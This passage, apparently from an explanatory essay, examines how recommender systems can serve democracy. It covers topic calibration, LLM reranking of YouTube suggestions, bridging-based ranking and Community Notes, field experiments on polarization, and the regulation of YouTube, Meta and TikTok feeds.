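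The researchers tested NAILS on records from over a million readers of the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*. The two targets were the mix of articles the editors had made available and equal shares for every category. They compared NAILS with CaliRec, an older method that builds each reader's list one article at a time to fit the target. The table shows how far the average reader's top ten articles were from each target at the best setting. The distance measure differs from RADio's. A perfect match scores 0, and there is no upper limit.

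| Target | No steering | NAILS | CaliRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' mix | 3.80 | 3.42 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares | 4.87 | 3.16 | 0.03 |

NAILS hardly changed how well an individual's list matched the editors' mix. When Kruse and colleagues combined everyone's recommendations, NAILS matched the mix much better, and came closer to it than CaliRec did.

Whether a recommender balances topics within each reader's list or only across all lists matters for democracy. A newspaper that wants half politics and half sport could meet its target by giving one reader ten articles on politics and another reader ten on sport. A liberal might accept this, but under the participatory model the newspaper would have failed the reader who got no politics.

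Steering the system towards the editors' mix slightly improved its predictions of what people would click on, so a publisher may be able to follow its editors' priorities without losing readers. Steering it towards equal shares generally made the predictions worse. Equal shares would also give music as much space as news, which none of the four models requires.

All these results come from past records, and no reader saw the new lists. Real readers might ignore the articles that editors most want them to read. Someone who opens 10% of sports articles and 2% of political ones will read ten sports articles and two political ones from a feed with 100 of each. RADio would still score that feed as perfectly balanced. The 2020 paper on the five measures acknowledged that recommenders have limited power over what people choose, and any measure based only on what a system shows will miss what people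 actually read.

### Asking a language model for variety

Broad categories don't distinguish a careful report on an election from a conspiracy theory about it. A language model can process the text of both, so researchers have begun to specify social aims for it in plain English.

Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, used the YouTube viewing histories of 97 American adults, divided into 9,848 short sessions. For each session, three language models re-ranked YouTube's suggestions for what to watch next, using summaries of those suggestions and of the last ten videos watched. With one prompt, the models had to match the person's interests as well as possible. With the other, they also had to broaden the range of topics and political views and demote conspiratorial or extreme videos.

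When the models only personalised, their rankings were more relevant than YouTube's but politically narrower. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos. The second prompt substantially reduced this with all three models. Its rankings were less relevant than those from pure personalisation, but still more relevant than YouTube's.

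This is encouraging, because a publisher could add such an instruction without building a new recommender. But the researchers measured harmful content with an automatic label, and human reviewers disagreed with that label on 38% of the videos it flagged. The instruction to broaden political views also doesn't specify whether each side should get equal space or space in proportion to its support. That decision is left to the language model, whereas RADio and NAILS would require editors to make it openly. As with NAILS, nobody used the re-ranked lists.

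### How strong is the evidence for filter bubbles?

The evidence that recommenders cause filter bubbles is weaker than the worry about them suggests. Eli Pariser popularised the term in 2011 for feeds that show people only what they already like or believe, and such feeds worry many people who want recommenders to serve democracy.

Ghasemian and colleagues summarise recent audits of YouTube, which found no "rabbit holes" leading to extremism and only very mild political narrowing. When YouTube offered extreme videos, people mostly watched them by their own choice. In another experiment, automated accounts imitated people with extreme tastes, and YouTube steered them towards more moderate videos. Researchers still dispute whether YouTube's recommendations lean to one political side.

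A high fragmentation score doesn't prove that personalisation has put readers in bubbles either. In the MSN test, the four modern recommenders scored between 0.88 and 0.90, so different readers saw very different stories. But a system that picked the most-clicked articles scored 0.89. If it had been picking from the same articles for every reader, its lists should have been much more alike. Most of the fragmentation therefore probably came from differences in the articles available to each reader before ranking.

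Even where bubbles exist, they aren't always bad for democracy. Helberger points out that people from a marginalised group may need to talk among themselves before they have the confidence to speak to everyone else. But a supporter of deliberation would worry about the same bubble if its members never heard an opposing view.

The case for a democratic recommender doesn't depend on filter bubbles. Newspapers had a duty to report important news long before they had algorithms, and a football fan can miss news about the benefits plan without being in a filter bubble. But YouTube's record offers little reassurance to a company that switches to a new kind of recommender, because the language models did narrow people's political recommendations when they weren't told to avoid it.

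### Public broadcasters

Public broadcasters have legal duties to serve the public, so they can't simply choose the model of democracy that suits them. Researchers interviewed 11 BBC staff and representatives of six other European broadcasters for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022).

Almost every broadcaster said it needed recommendations to compete for audiences. Koen Muylaert of Belgium's VRT argued that a broadcaster can inspire people only if they use its services a lot. Recommendations can also help people find programmes they would otherwise miss. BBC Sounds has more than 200,000 items, and editors can fit only a tiny fraction of them into a broadcast schedule or onto a page they curate.

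Personalisation makes some of the broadcasters' duties harder to fulfil. One is universality, the duty to serve everyone. A personalised service may reach more people, but they will have less of a shared experience. Another is impartiality. The BBC has traditionally aimed for balance over time, so Thursday's interview with one politician could balance Monday's interview with her opponent. A recommender might send a listener only Monday's interview. The BBC could check the balance of what each person receives over a month, but it would then have to keep a record of their political listening. Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German broadcaster, told the researchers that it would not even collect its audience's demographic data.

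Broadcasters have tried to keep editors involved in recommendation. Swedish Radio scores its news items against its own public values, which forced it to state those values more clearly. Several broadcasters share a recommender called PEACH, developed through the European Broadcasting Union, partly because they had too little control over systems bought from outside companies. "No black box should be your editorial line," said Sébastien Noir, the union's head of software. Building a system in-house doesn't entirely solve this problem, since editors may not understand what their own data scientists have built.

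The Ada Lovelace Institute also noticed a risk in making the values so explicit. When hundreds of editors each interpret "diversity" or "impartiality" in their own way, their mistakes partly cancel out, and their judgements can shift as society changes. A recommender applies one interpretation every time, so a mistake in that interpretation affects the whole audience. However, a single rule is easier to inspect and correct than hundreds of private judgements.

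The broadcasters agreed that audiences now expect personalisation, but few offered evidence. The institute advised against adopting recommenders widely without evidence that the public wanted or needed them.

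## Should it favour content that opposing groups both value?

People who see both sides of an issue given equal space may still despise one another, so some researchers judge a recommender by its effect on relations between groups. They define an ethical recommender as one that reduces hostility, or at least stops rewarding the people who stir it up. Their best-known proposal is bridging-based ranking.

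### Diverse approval

In *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Belfer Center, 2022), Aviv Ovadya, who studies the social effects of technology, argued that engagement ranking is a "centrifugal" force because it gives divisive people attention they can turn into money and power. He wanted platforms to rank posts in a way that brings people back together. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defined the goal as more "mutual understanding and trust across divides", so that people can cooperate or at least argue productively.

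A platform can't observe trust one post at a time, so it needs a proxy. Ovadya and Thorburn think the most promising one is "diverse approval", which means that people who would normally disagree with each other respond well to the same item. They doubt that simply showing people more posts from the other side helps, since some research suggests that doing so indiscriminately makes relations worse.

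*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses a simple formula for diverse approval:

bridging score = min(p₁, p₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the share of each opposing group that approves of an item, and the item's score is the lower of the two. In this invented example, 80% of a platform's users lean left and 20% lean right.

| Post | Left approves | Right approves | All users | Bridging score |
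|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at conservatives | 60% | 2% | 48% | 2% |
| Argument for taxing landlords more | 45% | 12% | 38% | 12% |
| Guide to a new law on rents | 35% | 30% | 34% | 30% |

Suppose a platform has more left-leaning than right-leaning users, and an insult liked only by the left gets more likes in total than a post both groups value. An engagement ranking based on likes from similar people would show a left-leaning reader the insult first. Counting everyone's likes together would also put the insult first, because the left has more users. Bridging differs from majority rule because it would rank the post both groups value above the insult.

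People can also approve of content without agreeing with it. A conservative landlord could oppose the tax and still appreciate a fair argument for it. Ovadya and Thorburn also treat bridging as a matter of degree. A company could add a bridging term to its ranking score alongside the terms for likes and replies, and would have to decide how much weight to give it.

### How Community Notes works

The best-known working example is Community Notes, which X launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. These ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X then fits a model that predicts how each rater *u* will rate each note *n*. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the equation:

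predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is higher for generous raters. The model also gives each rater a position, fᵤ, and each note a position, fₙ, on a line of viewpoints. The product of the two positions is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The model estimates these positions from which people tend to rate the same notes alike, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing.

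The remaining term, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoints would explain. The core model labels a note helpful, which allows X to display it, only if iₙ is at least 0.40. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, used the same threshold.

Suppose the baseline is 0.2, every rater is equally generous, and raters are at either +1 or −1 on the line. Raters at +1 give a partisan note 0.9 on average, and those at −1 give it 0.1. The model can fit these ratings with iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1. A second note gets 0.7 from both sides, which gives iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0. Only the second note passes. If 90 of the 100 raters were at +1, the partisan note would still fail, even though its average rating would be higher, at 0.82 against 0.70.

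The example leaves out a penalty that X applies to large values when it fits the model. The penalty on iₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that this has the same effect as starting every note with about nine raters who found it no help at all. In the simplest case, a note whose iₙ would settle at 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty makes it harder for a few friends to get a note shown, but it also delays or blocks good notes. More than 178,000 notes met all the core model's other conditions but stayed hidden because iₙ was too low.

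*Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X also places viewpoints on a single line to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. But people can disagree about more than one thing. If both left and right include people who trust health officials and people who don't, a note about vaccines could win approval at both ends of the line and still divide the public.

Community Notes is stronger evidence that a platform can measure approval from opposing groups than that a feed should rank posts by it. Its raters volunteer to judge whether notes are helpful, while most people scrolling through a feed are not trying to judge what they see. Thorburn and Ovadya acknowledged in Nieman Lab that Facebook and X had used bridging logic, but not in their main feeds.

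### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms in people's own feeds. The researchers chose three from entries to a competition and added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. It included 9,386 people who had kept the extension for at least a week, each randomly assigned to one of the five algorithms or to a control group with ordinary feeds.

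The main measure was an index of affective polarization. One part was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their feelings towards each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The other asked how comfortable they would be having friends from each side. The table shows changes in the index in standard deviations (SD).

| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
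| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
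| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted average Democrats and Republicans would both value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, matched to the person's interests | −0.044 SD |

Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own side and the other side shrank by about 1.5 degrees. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with opponents or support for political violence.

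Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's announcement of the results, says nobody knows why the platforms differed. The changes are tiny, but they count against the assumption that a platform with a less divisive feed must lose its audience.

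Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have been depressing, or that the new posts displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. Add News would be hard to justify under an ethics based only on what users want, because a company that used it would be asking them to accept a slightly worse feed for the sake of their relations with other people.

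The result for polarization is fairly fragile. A treatment that did nothing would produce a result this strong about one time in 20 on any single outcome, and the experiment had ten main outcomes. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, which is reassuring, but the researchers compared all five with the same control group, so a chance change in that group could have affected every comparison. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

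The experiment is also weaker evidence about bridging than about feeds in general. Of the five rankings, Diverse Approval was the closest to Ovadya and Thorburn's proposal, and its effect was not statistically significant. The largest reduction came from Add News, which was designed to improve people's knowledge of the news but didn't. The differences between the five rankings were too small to show that any one was better than another, so the result for Diverse Approval isn't evidence that the approach fails.

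### Two other field experiments

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change feeds on X during the 2024 campaign. The 1,256 participants took part for ten days and saw altered feeds for the last seven. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. In one experiment the extension moved these posts down the feed, and in a parallel one it added more of them.

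The researchers' 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, and people who saw more reported more, but these differences had gone by the final survey. Neither change to the feed significantly affected how often people used X, liked posts or shared them.

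The two experiments support each other, because removing hostile posts and adding them had opposite effects. The estimates are imprecise, though. The true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, even though the extension cut people's exposure to them by 91%. The figures also aren't quite comparable with Stray's 1.5 degrees, which refers to the gap between feelings towards the two sides, while Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards opponents.

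William Brady and colleagues at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago ran an experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build custom feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they gave each of 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and one showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive discussion more likely.

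*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* compared an engagement feed, a newest-first feed and a diversified feed on Bluesky. After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80% more moral outrage than the newest-first feed. People who used it thought that people in their network disliked the other side more. Those with the diversified feed saw less outrage and toxicity than those with the engagement feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. However, according to a summary of the paper, the diversified feed did not significantly reduce animosity.

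In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says his team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only tried to represent users' voices more evenly. That doesn't fit Northwestern's description of the feed, since somebody has to decide what counts as toxic or constructive. The fall in toxicity is also less surprising because the designers had built it in. The finding about enjoyment is more informative, since no filter could guarantee it.

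### How to read such small effects

An effect of 0.027 SD is very hard to notice in individuals. If polarization follows a bell curve, a random person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a random person with an ordinary one about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the ranking had no effect. Stray and colleagues correctly point out that a fall of 1.5 degrees would reverse about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization. This sounds impressive partly because polarization rises so slowly, at about 0.6 degrees a year.

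The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone. Their extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and some participants may have done as little as 30% of their social media use on a desktop. If half of the average participant's use was on a phone and the effect grew in proportion, changing every feed would narrow the gap by about 3 degrees. Other attempts to reduce polarization, mostly one-off conversations or exercises, have an average effect of 5.4 degrees. Those effects tend to wear off, but a company can leave a ranking in place for years.

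It is unclear how well any of these results would apply to other people and settings. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and Bluesky's users also lean left. Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. All three experiments took place in the United States around the same election, when feeds contained an unusual amount of hostility to remove.

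Ranking may also affect the people who post more than the people who read. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what anyone can see. A feed could then do serious damage even if experiments on readers found little. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and suggests that the audience's feedback to people who post is by far the largest effect of social media. Both have in mind cases like the Polish party that reported making its posts more negative after Facebook changed its formula in 2018.

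Bridging might change incentives for the people who produce content. In the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good for Democracy?*, Ovadya predicted that it would free politicians from having to cater to engagement algorithms and make serious journalism more profitable. None of the three field experiments could test this, because a politician with a million followers will not change her style when only a few thousand people have a browser extension. Brady's participants didn't change how they posted either, but the experiment had changed what they read without changing how many people would see their posts.

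Posters also might not respond as Ovadya hopes. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that people may post sarcastic imitations of curiosity and compassion if a platform rewards them. A platform would have to try bridging on a whole community, perhaps a whole country, to find out which response was more common.

### Is warmth the right target?

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other, so it can fall without people liking their opponents more. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge felt warmer towards the other side but also cooler towards their own, and both changes narrowed the gap. A feed that made everybody despise both parties equally would eliminate it. The rise in general trust suggests that this didn't happen in the challenge, but it could happen if a company optimised for the gap alone.

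Warmth between partisans may also be a poor indicator of their support for violence. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an intervention that reduced hostility between partisans but increased their support for partisan violence. They accept that no formula can decide whether this was an improvement, and recommend using several measures at once.

### Does bridging favour bland content?

If the invented example also included a photo of a puppy, approved by 70% of the left and 68% of the right, the photo's bridging score would be 68%, more than twice that of the guide to the rent law. Yet a feed full of such photos would do nothing for political debate. Ovadya and Thorburn raise this problem themselves, and want platforms to combine diverse approval with other signals that reward more substantial posts.

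The Diverse Approval ranking compared political posts only with other political posts, so that they wouldn't lose out to uncontroversial content such as posts about puppies. But a vague political post such as "We all want safer streets" might still rank above any actual proposal about policing.

There is some evidence that favouring content that opposing groups both value wouldn't reward vagueness. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* examined four sets of statements from Polis, a website where people vote on one another's ideas about public policy. Vague statements were no better than specific ones at winning support from both main opinion groups, and concrete solutions may have been what appealed to both. But people visit Polis to discuss policy, and they may be less patient with detail when reading casually.

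The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports a controlled experiment in which 1,000 Americans gave their views on six topics before and after seeing a feed of three posts. Posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved of brought the two groups' beliefs closer together in some cases. Posts chosen because a person's own political side approved of them produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet participants rated those feeds as more insightful. The improvement in accuracy came from a different ranking, designed for that purpose, so a platform that wants well-informed users probably needs to do more than favour posts that both sides approve of.

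### Does it mute minorities?

Austin Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, replied to Ovadya that a bridging algorithm could soften public debate and silence some views. He asked whether climate campaigners should tone down deeply troubling news. Ovadya and Thorburn would answer that diverse approval requires goodwill, not agreement, so campaigners could share the same news without contempt. But this works only if people are willing to approve of an unwelcome message, and many won't be.

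The problem is worse for small groups. In another invented example, wheelchair users are a small share of both the left and the right.

| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Wheelchair users approve | Score with two groups | Score with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about broken station lifts | 25% | 15% | 90% | 15% | 15% |
| Joke about wheelchair users | 40% | 40% | 3% | 40% | 3% |

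When a post's score is the lowest approval it gets from any group, and only two groups are counted, the joke about wheelchair users scores much higher than their complaint. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that left and right can share a prejudice, and that a platform may need extra rules about which divisions to bridge. Counting wheelchair users as a third group lowers the joke's score but can't raise the complaint's, because the other two groups' approval hasn't changed. Counting a minority as a group can therefore let it veto what others post about it without helping its own grievances reach an audience.

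*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) starts from a different principle, that people with diverse viewpoints should all be able to get attention for their views. It also notes that the choice of groups to bridge greatly affects what people see. A platform could reserve some places in the feed for posts that matter intensely to a few people and rank the rest by bridging. It would then need to decide which small groups deserve those places, since groups other than wheelchair users also have intense views.

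### Does it treat conflict as a fault?

Clyde also objects that bridging treats pluralism as a problem to solve, when "sometimes extremes are good and necessary to move society forward". He contrasts bridging with citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public spend days discussing an issue and leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection. People who receive a re-ranked feed take no part in such a discussion.

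Proponents reply that they want better conflict rather than less of it. Stray and colleagues borrow from peacebuilding the idea of turning destructive conflict into constructive conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn add that every system for directing attention already rewards some kinds of conflict, so leaving the present ranking alone isn't neutral either. But they concede that some groups may be too abhorrent to bridge with, and that destructive conflict may sometimes drive social change.

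Whether bridging suppresses legitimate conflict depends on what the classifier looks for. One of the eight attitudes in Piccardi's experiment was opposition to cooperation between the parties. If both parties agreed to cut disability benefits, a campaigner's post urging politicians to reject the deal could count as expressing that attitude, even though it insults nobody and may be right. The extension would move her post down only if it expressed at least three more of the eight attitudes. That protects her unless her post is also angry and distrustful, as posts by people about to lose their income often are. A classifier that looked only for insults and threats would be less likely to move her post down, but it might reduce hostility less, because posts opposing cooperation were among those that predicted colder feelings in Piccardi's data.

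Ovadya would let the people affected by a recommender decide what it should reward, through some form of vote or assembly, and would make bridging the default. The default matters a lot because most platforms have no such process. Until they do, their staff will decide which conflicts are constructive.

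## Who decides which content is harmful?

A platform that demotes harmful posts needs a definition of harm, and whoever writes it gains power over what everyone else sees. The company usually writes the definition, but governments have begun to write their own. Some government definitions focus on how a feed affects people over weeks or months instead of on any single post.

### YouTube's borderline content

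In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were videos that promoted a fake cure for a serious illness, claimed the earth was flat or made blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of YouTube's videos. The videos stayed on the site, people could still find them by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

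YouTube uses outside evaluators to identify these videos. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019, each video they assess gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on videos about medical treatments. YouTube trains classifiers on the evaluators' consensus and uses them to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. The evaluators, who also judge quality, follow public guidelines of more than 160 pages that Google wrote for rating search results.

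When Gizmodo asked who defined "borderline" content, a YouTube spokesperson replied, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies." YouTube said it asked evaluators whether a video promoted unsubstantiated conspiracy theories or verifiably inaccurate information. It described the evaluators as "everyday people" from across the United States, but would not say who they were or which organisations they belonged to.

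YouTube's answer is hard to accept because the company still decides what counts as harmful. The evaluators judge individual videos, but YouTube chose the evaluators, the guidelines and the questions. It also decides how confident a classifier must be before it demotes a video, and how far to demote it.

### What the 70% fall measures

YouTube reported that by the autumn of 2019, Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. It compared a 28-day average from September and October with the level in January. The figure excludes time people spent on the same videos when they found them through searches, subscriptions or links on other sites.

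The fall in viewing that YouTube reports probably also depends on which borderline videos its classifiers can recognise. Suppose that before the change people spent 1,000 hours on recommended borderline videos, and the classifiers recognised the videos that accounted for 800 of those hours. If demotion cut the 800 hours to 240, YouTube could report a 70% fall. But the other 200 hours would be unaffected, so the total would fall to 440 hours, a drop of only 56%. Outsiders can't calculate the gap between the reported and true falls without a list of the demoted videos and the classifiers' error rates.

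By March 2021 YouTube had extended the policy to every country where it operates. Its stated goal is to keep views of borderline videos recommended from unsubscribed channels "below 0.5%", but YouTube doesn't specify what the 0.5% is a share of. If it means all views, a site with a billion views a day could meet the goal and still send people to borderline videos almost five million times a day. Tubefilter (2022) reported that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said "significantly below 1%" of the views on borderline content came from recommendations. That would be a much stronger claim, because it would mean that recommendations led to fewer than 10,000 of every million views of borderline videos.

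YouTube still listed the policy and the 0.5% goal among its commitments in June 2025. However, YouTube defines "borderline" in relation to its other rules, which have changed. In September 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that YouTube would give creators a chance to return if they had been banned under COVID-19 and election rules it had since dropped. When YouTube drops a rule, videos it used to remove may become borderline or fully acceptable, even if its definition of "borderline" stays the same.

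### A test from outside

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked YouTube's recommendations without the company's help for its report *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024). Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl, watched videos about eating disorders and recorded the top ten suggestions beside each one. CBS News reported that they judged about a third of the recommendations (344) harmful, meaning that the videos glamorised eating disorders, bullied people about their weight or showed behaviour that viewers could imitate.

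The researchers then reported 100 harmful videos to YouTube. According to The Independent, YouTube removed 17, restricted one to adults and added a crisis support link to another. It left the other 81 as they were. Either YouTube's moderators had missed obvious violations or they applied a different standard from CCDH.

CCDH repeated the study in July 2026. In *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there's more work to do*, Gutelle reports that harmful videos had fallen from one in three recommendations to one in nine. *YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds* (2026), a BBC article republished by Citinewsroom, gives the British results. After a simulated British girl watched ten videos about dieting and body image, one in ten of the next 100 recommendations was harmful, down from one in four in 2024. None of the harmful videos came with a link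 to crisis support.

Google removed the videos that CCDH featured in its report and said they had broken its rules, so by its own account they were not borderline. Its systems had failed to find videos that its definition of harm already covered.

A CCDH researcher told the BBC that the improvement showed regulation has an impact, and MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) notes that it coincided with the enforcement of new British and European laws. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers got similar results with American accounts, which those laws don't cover. YouTube may have changed its system worldwide because of the laws, or for other reasons. The British test also started from only ten videos. It shows what YouTube recommends to a girl who has watched nothing else, which helps in judging the danger to her but not in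 estimating how many girls see such videos.

### Meta changes its mind

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used a classifier to estimate how likely a professional fact-checker would be to call a post false, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. The classifier used signals such as the poster's record and comments from readers who didn't believe the post. Meta sent likely hoaxes to outside fact-checkers and demoted the ones they rated false. For a time it also demoted posts still waiting for a verdict, but Mark Zuckerberg ended that practice in August 2024.

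On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and replace it with notes written by volunteers, modelled on X's. Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company removed too much harmless content, and that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. He added that Meta demoted too much content because its systems predicted that it might break the rules. He said the company would end most of those demotions and require greater confidence for the rest.

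Platformer reported from an internal document that Meta had told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation in the United States altogether, which the announcement had not made clear. According to Platformer, Meta did this even though its own analyses had found that its classifiers could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. Meta declined to comment.

Some free-speech groups were sympathetic to Meta's reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), which campaigns for civil liberties online, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation makes many mistakes, and noted reports that some of these mistakes had censored LGBTQ+ content. But it also recommended fact-checking as a way to respond to falsehoods without censorship. Index on Censorship's *Will Meta's changes to content moderation work?* (2025) questioned whether the changes would do much for free expression,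 and suggested that Meta was also trying to win the trust of the incoming Trump administration.

The error rate Kaplan cited is a good reason to remove fewer posts and to be slower to demote a post on a prediction alone. It's a weaker reason to stop demoting posts that a fact-checker has examined and found false. Zuckerberg's charge of bias does apply to those posts, but Meta could have responded by publishing the disputed verdicts or by requiring agreement between fact-checkers of different political views.

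The episode also makes it harder to separate companies from governments as judges of harmful content. Anyone in office has reason to pressure a company that can reverse its definition of harm in a day. Zuckerberg had complained that the Biden administration pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, and critics thought he was now accommodating Trump.

### Harm from one video, and harm from a thousand

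Classifiers like YouTube's and Meta's evaluate one item at a time, but regulators are now more interested in feeds that cause harm even when every item in them is acceptable.

| Source of the harm | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A single video | Advice on hiding an eating disorder from your parents | Remove or demote it |
| A long run of similar videos | Hundreds of cheerful videos about what thin people eat | Limit the repetition |
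| The way the app holds attention | Scrolling until 3 a.m., whatever is on | Switch off autoplay, add breaks |

A classifier that evaluates each video separately gives the three-hundredth diet video the same label as the first. To prevent the repetition, the recommender has to track what each person has already seen, and someone has to decide how many similar videos are too many.

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and serious harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute to each risk. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and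 effective measures.

The Act leaves companies to make the first judgment about what is harmful, and it doesn't list lawful videos that they must hide. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then judges how well they have done this, and it can fine very large platforms up to 6% of their annual worldwide revenue.

### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken both articles. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a person interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can harm people if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials called the finding EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major social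 media platform's engagement-based recommender.

The investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. After analysing about 20,000 with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, they concluded that TikTok's safeguards don't work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok also tries to spread similar videos out, which it calls "dispersion", but the Commission found this ineffective too.

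TikTok had recognised much of this risk itself. Its 2025 risk assessment, which Isola (2026) examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, uses the term "Concentrated Content" for runs of similar videos that may harm people even though each video is allowed. TikTok rated this risk as part of a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and spending too long on the app. It rated the category's overall risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

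Isola found that TikTok had supported the lower rating with figures on its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures aren't evidence that dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows.

TikTok may have better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with other users should show whether the changes reduced repeated exposure, though nobody can tell from one death what they would have prevented.

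TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision, but the public has less access because officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The reason is sensible, but for now outsiders can't check the Commission's measurements, just as they can't check YouTube's.

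The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch. This may fail to protect some of the people it is meant to help. It would do little for a teenager with an eating disorder who sincerely asks for more dieting videos, so TikTok would still need to limit repetition.

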